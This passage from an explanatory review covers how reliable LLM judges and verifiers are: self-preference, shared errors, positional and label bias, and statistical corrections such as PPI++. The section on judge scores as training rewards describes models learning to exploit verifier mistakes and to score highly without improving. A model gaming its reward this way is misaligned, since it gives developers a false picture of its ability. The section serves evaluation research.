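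Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this harder case in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The models solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged one another's solutions. Each judge received the problem and a solution, wrote out its reasoning and then labeled the solution correct or incorrect.

The study's main measure is verifier gain, the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. In the table above, the gain is 15 points for the strong model and 33 for the weak one. A verifier that accepts every answer has a gain of 0, although 80% of its verdicts on the strong model's answers would be right. Lu and colleagues therefore warn against choosing a verifier by its accuracy alone.

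Verifier gain is meant to predict how much a model improves if it keeps generating solutions until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers. The predicted gains correlated with the actual gains, and the correlation was stronger when solvers had up to ten attempts than when they had up to three.

Even when the correlation is strong, the predicted gains can be the wrong size. Suppose the strong model always solves the same 80 of 100 questions and always fails the other 20. More attempts never produce a right answer to those 20, so its accuracy stays at 80%, while the accuracy predicted from the verifier's precision is 95%.

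On average, gains were smallest when a model judged its own solutions, larger when it judged other models from its family, and largest when it judged models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. In the two Qwen families that Lu and colleagues examined, post-training for reasoning strengthened this pattern.

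Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, or they may already have checked their work while solving the problem, so a second check by the same model may find little that the first one missed. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait", which suggest such checking, appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

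Part of the difference in gain may also come from how much room each model has to improve. A model that solves 90% of the problems can gain at most 10 points by judging itself, but it can add far more when it judges weaker models. This limit doesn't apply to the false positive rate, but question difficulty also affects that rate. The few mistakes a strong model makes tend to be on hard questions, where any judge would struggle to spot them.

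Verification brought larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on tests of knowledge. A judge can check a finished Sudoku grid row by row without solving it first, but it can't confirm a chemistry fact without knowing it or being able to derive it.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. An influential early study (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognising their own summaries of news articles also preferred them more strongly, which suggested that judges favour text they recognise as theirs.

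A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore proposes a measure that subtracts a "gold" judgment of an answer's quality from the judge's score for its own answer. For example, if a judge prefers its own answers in 70% of comparisons and independent judges prefer them in 60%, its self-preference is 10 percentage points. Measuring against an even split instead would give 20 points.

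Some judges underrate their own answers. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, *UDA* (2025) reported differences of −38% to +90% between judges' ratings of their own answers and the ratings from other judges.

Even after controlling for answer quality, question difficulty can distort measurements of self-preference. A judge that answered a question wrongly often can't identify the right answer, so it may choose a wrong one whichever model wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) added a control for this. They first had each judge choose between its own inferior answer and a better one from another model. They then replaced the judge's answer with an inferior one from a third model and compared how often the judge chose the inferior answer in each case. They counted only the difference between these two rates as self-preference.

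These are some of the results for the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU:

| Judge | Questions | Chose its own wrong answer | Chose another model's wrong answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 210 | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 145 | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 109 | 46.8% | 39.5% | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173 | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
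| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |

The percentages are average probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but the control showed that it chose other models' wrong answers just as often. With the control, the larger judges still clearly preferred their own wrong answers, although the estimates for them are based on fewer questions.

Across all 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. This result depends on GPT-5's labels, which determined which summaries counted as inferior.

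Self-preference can matter even though it is small on average. A difference of 23 points could easily decide a close comparison. The bias was more persistent in open-ended tasks such as judging truthfulness. Having the judge reason before its verdict didn't reliably reduce the bias, and in some Qwen models it increased it.

### Self-preference in newer judges

The judges in that study were mostly models from 2024 or earlier. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the kind of yes-or-no criteria described earlier. It measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. Dividing this rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for unrelated models gives a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference.

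For programming problems, each criterion was whether the code passed a particular test, which the researchers could check by running it. For HealthBench, where no such check exists, they used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. The table shows half of the judges:

| Judge | Accuracy on code tests | Ratio on code tests | Ratio on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 | 1.54 |
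| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code but had by far the highest ratio between the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failed tests and the rate for other models' failed tests. A judge that rarely errs on other models' code can have a very high ratio even if its self-preference hardly affects the scores. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20% of its own failed tests and 1% of other models', for a ratio of 20. If its own code fails 10% of all tests, these mistakes raise its score by only 2 percentage points.

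Difficulty may explain some of the ratio too, since bugs in GPT-5's code are probably harder to spot than bugs in a weaker model's code. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for question difficulty and judge quality. On IFEval, a set of simple instructions such as "use no commas", most of the twelve ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were statistically significant.

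Self-preference mattered more for medical conversations, where it shifted model scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a group of judges did. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication or emergency referrals than for those about accuracy, and also stronger for criteria that subtract points.

Judges also favoured other models from their own family. This is a problem for a developer who tries to avoid self-preference by having one of its models grade another. In tests on IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they graded each one separately.

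In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the experiment by having models choose prewritten story elements, such as a character or an event, so a judge couldn't recognise its own phrasing. Ten models, most of them from 2026, each assembled 30 sets of 20 elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten then graded the 300 sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

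In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets, GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 higher, and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. But nearly all the judges gave Kimi's sets high scores. Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to separate self-preference from the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge. After this adjustment, self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

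That figure leaves out two judges that gave almost every set the same few scores. With all ten judges, the estimate was 0.18 points, but the average effect was not significant in a statistical model that let self-preference vary between judges. The differences between judges were large, so some could favour their own choices while others do the opposite, leaving the average close to zero. The experiment also can't show whether judges favour their own prose.

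### Does a model know its own mistakes?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found little sign that a model can recognise its own mistakes better than other models can. Such an advantage might have made self-preference acceptable. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer an MMLU question correctly, without showing them Llama's answer. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

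Those two figures are weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly. A program that always predicted "correct" would do about as well as either model.

In a second experiment, when the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted the correctness of both models' answers better than Llama did. Qwen is also better at MMLU, so knowing the subject seems to help a judge more than having written the answer.

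### Shared errors

Even a judge that does not favour the model it is grading can pass a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Without a reference answer, the judge may solve the problem itself and accept any answer that matches its own. Its reliability then depends on which questions it gets wrong as well as how many.

Suppose that a solver and a judge each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time. The judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own:

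| | Errors unrelated | Errors mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that both get wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 | 8 |
| Judge's verdicts that are right | 82% | 88% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 97% | 90% |

A judge that shares the answering model's errors looks more accurate than one that doesn't, because it rejects fewer right answers, but it also accepts four times as many wrong ones. An evaluator who compared the two judges by accuracy would choose the one that is worse at catching mistakes.

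Lu and colleagues found that a verifier accepted wrong solutions more often when its own solutions were more similar to those of the model it was judging. They measured similarity by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content and comparing the two models' numbers. The pattern held both within and between model families. Between families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

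They found the same pattern with a second measure, the probability the verifier gave to the solver's text. They adjusted this for how predictable each solver's text was to all verifiers, because almost any model gives high probabilities to short, conventional solutions.

Neither measure counts how often two models give the same wrong answer. Strong models may write similar solutions because they are often right, and their remaining mistakes may be hard for any judge to detect. A direct test would compare a verifier's false positive rate on questions it answers incorrectly with its rate on questions it answers correctly, using solutions of similar quality.

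Tests of verifiers can also miss shared errors. Before human annotation, CompassVerifier discarded every completion on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed, even if all three had made the same mistake. VerifierBench therefore contains many answers that are hard to judge, but none on which those three models were wrong in the same way.

A reference answer greatly reduces the risk, because the verifier no longer has to solve the problem. Using a judge from another model family also helped on average in Lu and colleagues' experiments. But models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so they may still make the same mistakes.

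### Order, length, style and labels

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 70% of pairs and picks the first one, regardless of quality, in the other 30%. Model A gives the better answer 80% of the time. If its answers always come first, it wins 86% of the comparisons, and if they always come second, it wins 56%. Randomising the order removes this advantage, but model A then wins 71% rather than 80%, so the models still look closer than they are.

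Pombal and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted a tie when the judge picked a different winner each time. This keeps the order from deciding the result but doubles the number of judgements. Graded scores avoid the problem because the judge grades each answer on its own. But a judge that chooses between labelled options can still favour one label, as most of the video models did in Weng and Huang's tests.

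Judges may also prefer longer answers or a certain tone. These preferences are harder to measure than the effect of order, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. To measure them, an evaluator would need to compare versions of an answer that have the same content but differ in length or style. According to Chae and colleagues, studies from 2023 to 2025 documented biases related to order, length and tone, but current judges may be more or less sensitive to these factors.

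A verifier that only compares a final answer with a reference should be less affected by style. The risk is greatest for broad questions, such as how helpful an answer is, because length and style can be part of what the judge is supposed to assess.

Telling the judge who wrote an answer can have a large effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues matched sets that a judge had rated about equally, then described each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The descriptions were sometimes false. These are the average scores out of 7:

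| Actual source | Described as the judge's own | Described as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labeling an answer as the judge's own raised its score by about 0.4 points, while the answer's actual source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. An evaluator can easily avoid this bias in a benchmark by leaving out the author's name, but it is harder to avoid when a model reviews its own draft within a single conversation, where the authorship is obvious.

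Naming a real model as the author can also affect scores. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Saraf and others in which blog posts got higher scores when labelled as Claude's and lower scores when labelled as Gemini's. A judge's scores may therefore depend on a model's reputation as well as on whether the judge wrote the answer itself.

### Tasks beyond the judge's ability

Some questions have no reference answer and no quick check, and the judge may not understand the subject well enough to grade the answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them.

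Reliable labels were hard to get, even from experts. Four researchers rated the proposals for each research question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Their estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions. It rose to 68% afterwards, counting only ratings they were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

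The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though they were among the strongest models at other tasks. With 92 pairs, each result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5's score could be due to chance.

Fable 5 showed some sign of ability, agreeing with the labels on 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on such pairs, models pay too much attention to how directly a proposal answers the question. A judge with this specific fault may be easier to improve than one that can't tell good research from bad.

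Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with human researchers. But the benchmark measures agreement with current researchers, so a model can also lose points where the researchers are mistaken.

Looking up information can help a judge that lacks knowledge. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) had ten models assess 300 papers from six disciplines, with and without tools. Fable 5 and three Qwen models scored between about 20 and 33 without tools and between 47 and 52 with them, which is still a D on the benchmark's grading scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved much less, from 30.2 to 34.5 with structured tools. The tools included data on publications and citations, so part of the improvement may come from seeing how other scientists received a paper.

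Despite these results, models may still judge some difficult work well. Checking can be much easier than solving, as with Sudoku, and a reference solution can make up for missing knowledge. In Ma and colleagues' experiments with mathematical proofs, o3 graded much more accurately once it had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Research proposals are hard to check and have no reference solution, since nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed.

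### When a judge's score becomes a training reward

Developers also use judges in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many problems and training makes high-scoring completions more likely. A judge's mistakes then affect what the model learns as well as how well it appears to perform.

Liu and colleagues compared several verifiers in this role. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, with a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of completions for each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The table shows the accuracy of the trained models in percent, averaged over 32 trials per problem:

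| Source of the reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 34.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Math-Verify, a rule-based tool | 63.1 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Tencent's 7-billion-parameter verifier | 80.5 | 17.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6 | 19.6 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.2 | 19.8 | 16.6 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 82.2 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 83.3 | 21.2 | 17.2 |

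Training with each model-based verifier produced a much better solver than training with the rule did. A likely reason is that rules reject right answers in unexpected formats. If a rule rejects every completion in a group, they all get the same score, and the solver learns nothing from that problem even if some of its answers were right.

The differences between the model-based verifiers are much smaller. Qwen2.5-32B came within 2 points of CompassVerifier-7B on all three tests, although its accuracy on VerifierBench is only 64%, compared with 87.5% for CompassVerifier-7B when invalid answers count as wrong. VerifierBench consists of disputed cases, and most completions in training are probably easier to judge. The larger CompassVerifier also did little or no better than the smaller one. A verifier's score on hard cases is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be as a reward.

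A model at the start of training is often wrong, so a verifier that judges most answers correctly can still reward more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose 3% of the model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 194 wrong ones, so only about one in eight rewarded answers is right.

Training can still work under these conditions if the judge's mistakes are random. A right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the model still scores higher by solving problems, and the mistakes mainly slow learning down.

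Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If the verifier accepts one kind of wrong answer more often than it accepts right ones, training teaches the model to produce more of that kind. The verifier's false positive rate then rises, even though the verifier hasn't changed. An error rate measured on ordinary completions can therefore be far lower than the rate on completions from a model trained against the verifier.

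Verifiers can even accept answers that have no real content. Liu and colleagues consider invalid completions, such as repetitive or truncated ones, especially open to this kind of exploitation, which is one reason they gave them a separate label. Accuracy still rose on all three of their tests, so there is no sign that exploitation cancelled out the benefits of training. A model couldn't have done well on AIME problems merely by writing in a way its verifier tended to accept, because the answers are whole numbers that a simple rule can check.

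Open-ended tasks provide no such check. Pombal and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own verdicts may learn to produce answers it scores highly without getting better at the task. Rao and Callison-Burch found a mild version of this problem when they used a separate judge to guide revisions of scientific reviews. That judge's scores for the reviews rose more than twice as much as another judge's did.

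## Can a judge's errors be measured and corrected?

An evaluator can measure how often a judge errs in each direction, and correct its scores, by having humans grade some of the same answers. Two rates describe a pass-or-fail judge. Sensitivity is the share of right answers it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 70% of a model's answers. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the passes consist of 0.95θ right answers and 0.20(1 − θ) wrong ones. Setting the sum equal to 0.70 and solving for θ gives

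true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A judge's mistakes tend to raise weak models' scores and lower strong models' scores. With this judge, the two effects cancel out when a model's true accuracy is 80%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the pass rate. An error of one percentage point grows to 1.3 points when J is 0.75, and to 10 points when J is 0.1.

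### When error rates differ between models

Measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and using them for every model saves human labels, but it can rank the models wrongly. Suppose the judge above passes 70% of model A's answers and 72% of model B's. If its error rates are the same for both, the corrected accuracies are 66.7% and 69.3%, and B leads. But if the judge fails only 70% of B's wrong answers, perhaps because the two belong to the same model family, B's accuracy is (0.72 + 0.70 − 1)/0.65 = 64.6%, and A is the better model.

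Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
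| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |

The shared correction gave a worse estimate than the raw result, with an interval far from the truth. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval is too wide to be useful.

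Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with intervals. A clear difference rules out using the same error rates to correct both models' scores, but doing so can still mislead when no clear difference is found. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

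A judge's error rates can also vary within one model's answers, for example between short and long ones. An evaluator can measure the error rates separately for each group, correct each group's pass rate and combine the results, but each group needs its own labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a grouped version of its method, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of accuracy.

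### The uncertainty in the error rates

The evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity only from a limited number of human labels, and this widens the interval around the corrected score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

Here p is the pass rate over n judged answers, θ is the corrected accuracy, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ right answers, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ wrong ones. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly, which helps when there are few labels.

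Suppose the judge in the first example graded 1,000 answers, and humans labelled another 200, of which 133 were right and 67 wrong. The corrected accuracy of 67% then has a 95% interval of ±6.6 points. The raw pass rate has a narrower interval of ±2.8 points, but it is centred on the wrong value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

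If the evaluator ignores the judge and averages the 200 human labels, the interval is ±6.5 points, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts have added no precision. Having the judge score an unlimited number of answers would narrow the corrected interval only to ±5.4 points, because the error rates would still be uncertain.

Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the correction beats plain human labels only if the judge is accurate enough. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, Lee and colleagues' condition requires both to be at least 85% when the model's accuracy is near 50%, and at least 93% when the model's accuracy is 90%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

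Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in that example passes 30% of all answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the corrected accuracy is 0 and the interval is cut off there. With the same judge and a model that is right half the time, the formula gives about 640 labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines human and judge grades in a different way that makes better use of the labels. It takes the judge's average over many answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the answers that humans have also graded. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, it passes 71% and humans pass 67%. The judge's pass rate on the labelled answers is 4 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled ones is 66%.

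A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less influence when they are unreliable:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance. At λ = 1 this is the calculation above, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. With a large sample and the best λ, the result is never less precise than the human labels alone. The table compares the 95% intervals for the judge in the first example, with 200 labels in every case:

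| Method | 1,000 judged answers | Unlimited judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.5 points | ±6.5 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±6.6 points | ±5.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 points | ±4.2 points |

PPI++ needs labels for a random sample of the tested model's own answers. If the labels come from an older collection with a different share of correct answers, its estimate is biased. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the sensitivity-specificity correction, which stays valid as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both collections. But Fiedler's biology results show that this condition can fail badly. PPI++ is the better choice for an evaluator who can label some of each model's answers.

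However, PPI++ doesn't make a very poor judge reliable. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

### How many labels can a judge save?

With unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For the judge in the first example, this factor is about 2.5, so 200 human labels give an estimate as precise as nearly 500 would without the judge.

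Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by at most a factor of 2. The limit applies to every method that gives unbiased estimates from right-or-wrong verdicts. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge also makes 10 mistakes, correctly failing the 10 wrong answers but also failing 10 right ones. Half of its fails are then false alarms, and the factor is 1.8.

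In the earlier example, where a solver and a judge each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, the factor is about 1.5, whether or not they share most of their errors. In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, Dorner and colleagues found factors above 2 only when some of the best models judged much weaker ones. This is a serious limitation when evaluating new models, which may be better than any available judge.

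Skipping the human labels is riskier still, because a better model can get a lower score when the judge's own answers serve as the key. Dorner and colleagues created fictitious better models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers on MMLU. Scoring these models against GPT-4's answers heavily distorted their ranking, although GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions. They also prove that, for questions with two options, the ranking reverses completely if every model is right wherever the judge is right. Each additional right answer then falls on a question that the judge gets wrong, so it counts as a mistake.

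A judge can agree closely with humans and still make such errors. If it agrees with the true labels 95% of the time, it can misstate a model's accuracy by up to 5 points in either direction, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only models more than 10 points apart.

A verifier with a reference answer can save far more labels. The one in the earlier example accepts 97% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is 50%, this verifier reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 8.6.

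### Correcting grades with several levels

For graded scores, a table of true and assigned grades takes the place of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose humans grade a sample of answers as wrong, partly right or right, and find that a judge grades them like this:

| True grade | Judged wrong | Judged partly right | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Partly right | 10% | 60% | 30% |
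| Right | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The judge then grades a new model's answers as 37% wrong, 25% partly right and 38% right. If w, s and r are the true shares of the three grades, each column of the table gives an equation:

0.7w + 0.1s = 0.37

0.2w + 0.6s + 0.1r = 0.25

0.1w + 0.3s + 0.9r = 0.38

The solution is w = 0.50, s = 0.20 and r = 0.30. With weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, the model's graded score falls from 0.505 to 0.40. Solving these equations means inverting the table, which works only if the judge treats each grade differently. If it graded wrong and partly right answers the same way, no calculation could recover the share of each.

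The number of labels depends on what the evaluator wants to know. These are the approximate numbers for a 95% interval of ±0.05 in this example, with randomly chosen answers to label and unlimited judged ones:

| Quantity | Human labels alone | Inverted table | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded score | 290 | 215 | 125 |
| Share of partly right answers | 245 | 1,180 | not calculated |

Inverting the table saves some labels when estimating the graded score, but estimating the share of partly right answers this way takes almost five times as many labels as human grading alone. The judge often confuses the partly right grade with its neighbours, and the inversion magnifies small errors in the table. PPI++ avoids the inversion because it can use each answer's weight directly. It is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who wants only the graded score, if the labels come from the same model.

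More grades make the table harder to estimate, because it has 2 unknown rates with two grades, 6 with three and 30 with six. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six grades from "strong reject" to "strong accept", a judge that overused the middle grades, and 200 labels. On average over ten simulations, the corrected counts were much closer to the true distribution than the raw counts were. For "weak accept", the true number was 250, the raw count was 312 and the corrected count was 265.

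A single evaluation cannot rely on such an average. The reported standard errors imply that the corrected count for "weak reject" typically varied by about 37 papers from one simulation to the next, while the raw count was only 22 too high. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades, or assuming that the judge never errs by more than a level or two.

### What can be known without human labels?

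As shown earlier, a judge that gives only pass or fail can rank models correctly without any labels if it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) make both assumptions in *LLMs Judging LLMs*. Given enough answers, the pass rates then put the models in the right order, but they don't determine the models' accuracies. For example, pass rates of 62% and 70% could come from a perfect judge and true accuracies of 62% and 70%, or from the judge in the first example and true accuracies of 56% and 67%.

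Vossler and colleagues also prove that, with at least two judges and four models, the ranking can be recovered if each judge's error rates are the same for every model except itself.

With three or more grades, even identical error rates for all models don't guarantee that the ranking can be recovered. Suppose a judge grades two models like this:

| | Judged wrong | Judged partly right | Judged right | Score with weights 0, 0.5, 1 |
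|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.475 |
| Model B | 39% | 19% | 42% | 0.515 |

If the judge makes no mistakes, model B is better. But the judge may be strict, grading half of all partly right answers as wrong and a quarter of all right answers as partly right. In that case, 10% of model A's answers are actually wrong, 50% are partly right and 40% are right, for a score of 0.65. For model B, the shares are 34%, 10% and 56%, for a score of 0.61, so model A is better. Both explanations fit the grades exactly, and collecting more grades from the same judge can't show which one is true.

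Merging "partly right" and "right" into a single passing grade doesn't restore the guarantee that holds for two-level grading. The strict judge wrongly fails partly right answers but never fully right ones, so its error rate on answers that should pass depends on the proportion of each kind a model produces.

Prior knowledge can narrow down the possibilities. Vossler and colleagues use a Bayesian model which assumes that judges tend to give grades close to the true one and that their error rates don't vary much between the models being graded. The evaluator can make these assumptions stronger or weaker, and can have more confidence in a ranking that stays the same over a wide range of settings. Models with very different grades are easy to rank this way, but ranking models with similar grades may require human labels.

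In experiments on five benchmarks, allowing large differences in error rates hardly changed the rankings on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SummEval (summaries) and MT-Bench. It changed them more on MMLU-Pro and on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The table shows how often 95% intervals for the models' ranks contained the true rank:

| Benchmark | Bayesian model | Resampling the judges' scores |
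|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 89% | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH | 74% | 37% |
| SummEval | 92% | 73% |
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% |

The Bayesian intervals were more reliable mainly because they were wider. The rankings improved little, and on GPQA a simple average of the judges' scores produced slightly better rankings. Even the Bayesian intervals were too narrow on Omni-MATH, where the ranks used as ground truth came from judges that had seen a reference answer.

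### Weighting weak verifiers

Several judges can reveal something about one another's accuracy without human labels, if their errors are unrelated. Suppose three verifiers are each equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Verifiers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. For two verifiers with accuracies a and b, unrelated errors imply that

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 2 × rate of agreement − 1.

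The right-hand sides for the three pairs are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64 for the square of A's factor, so A is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that uses a more general version of this calculation. Weaver turns the scores of many verifiers into yes-or-no votes, discards the least useful verifiers, estimates the accuracy of the rest and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. It uses labels for about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate what share of the answers are right.

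The team had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question and used 33 verifiers to pick one. Some of these were general models acting as judges and others were reward models, which developers train to score answers. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right, in percent:

| Method of choosing | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 |
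| Most common answer | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 |
| Perfect verifier | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |

Weaver averaged 87.7% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for choosing the most common answer and 91.9% for a perfect verifier. Running 33 verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained one 400-million-parameter verifier to imitate the combined score. It kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

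Estimates of accuracy can be wrong when verifiers share errors. Suppose B and C in the example make many of the same mistakes and agree on 80% of answers instead of 62%, but all three verifiers are as accurate as before. The calculation gives 75% for A, 97% for B and 82% for C, so A, the most accurate verifier, gets the least weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that each additional verifier helped less than the one before, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

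### Panels with shared errors

A panel of judges that vote on each answer has the same problem. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

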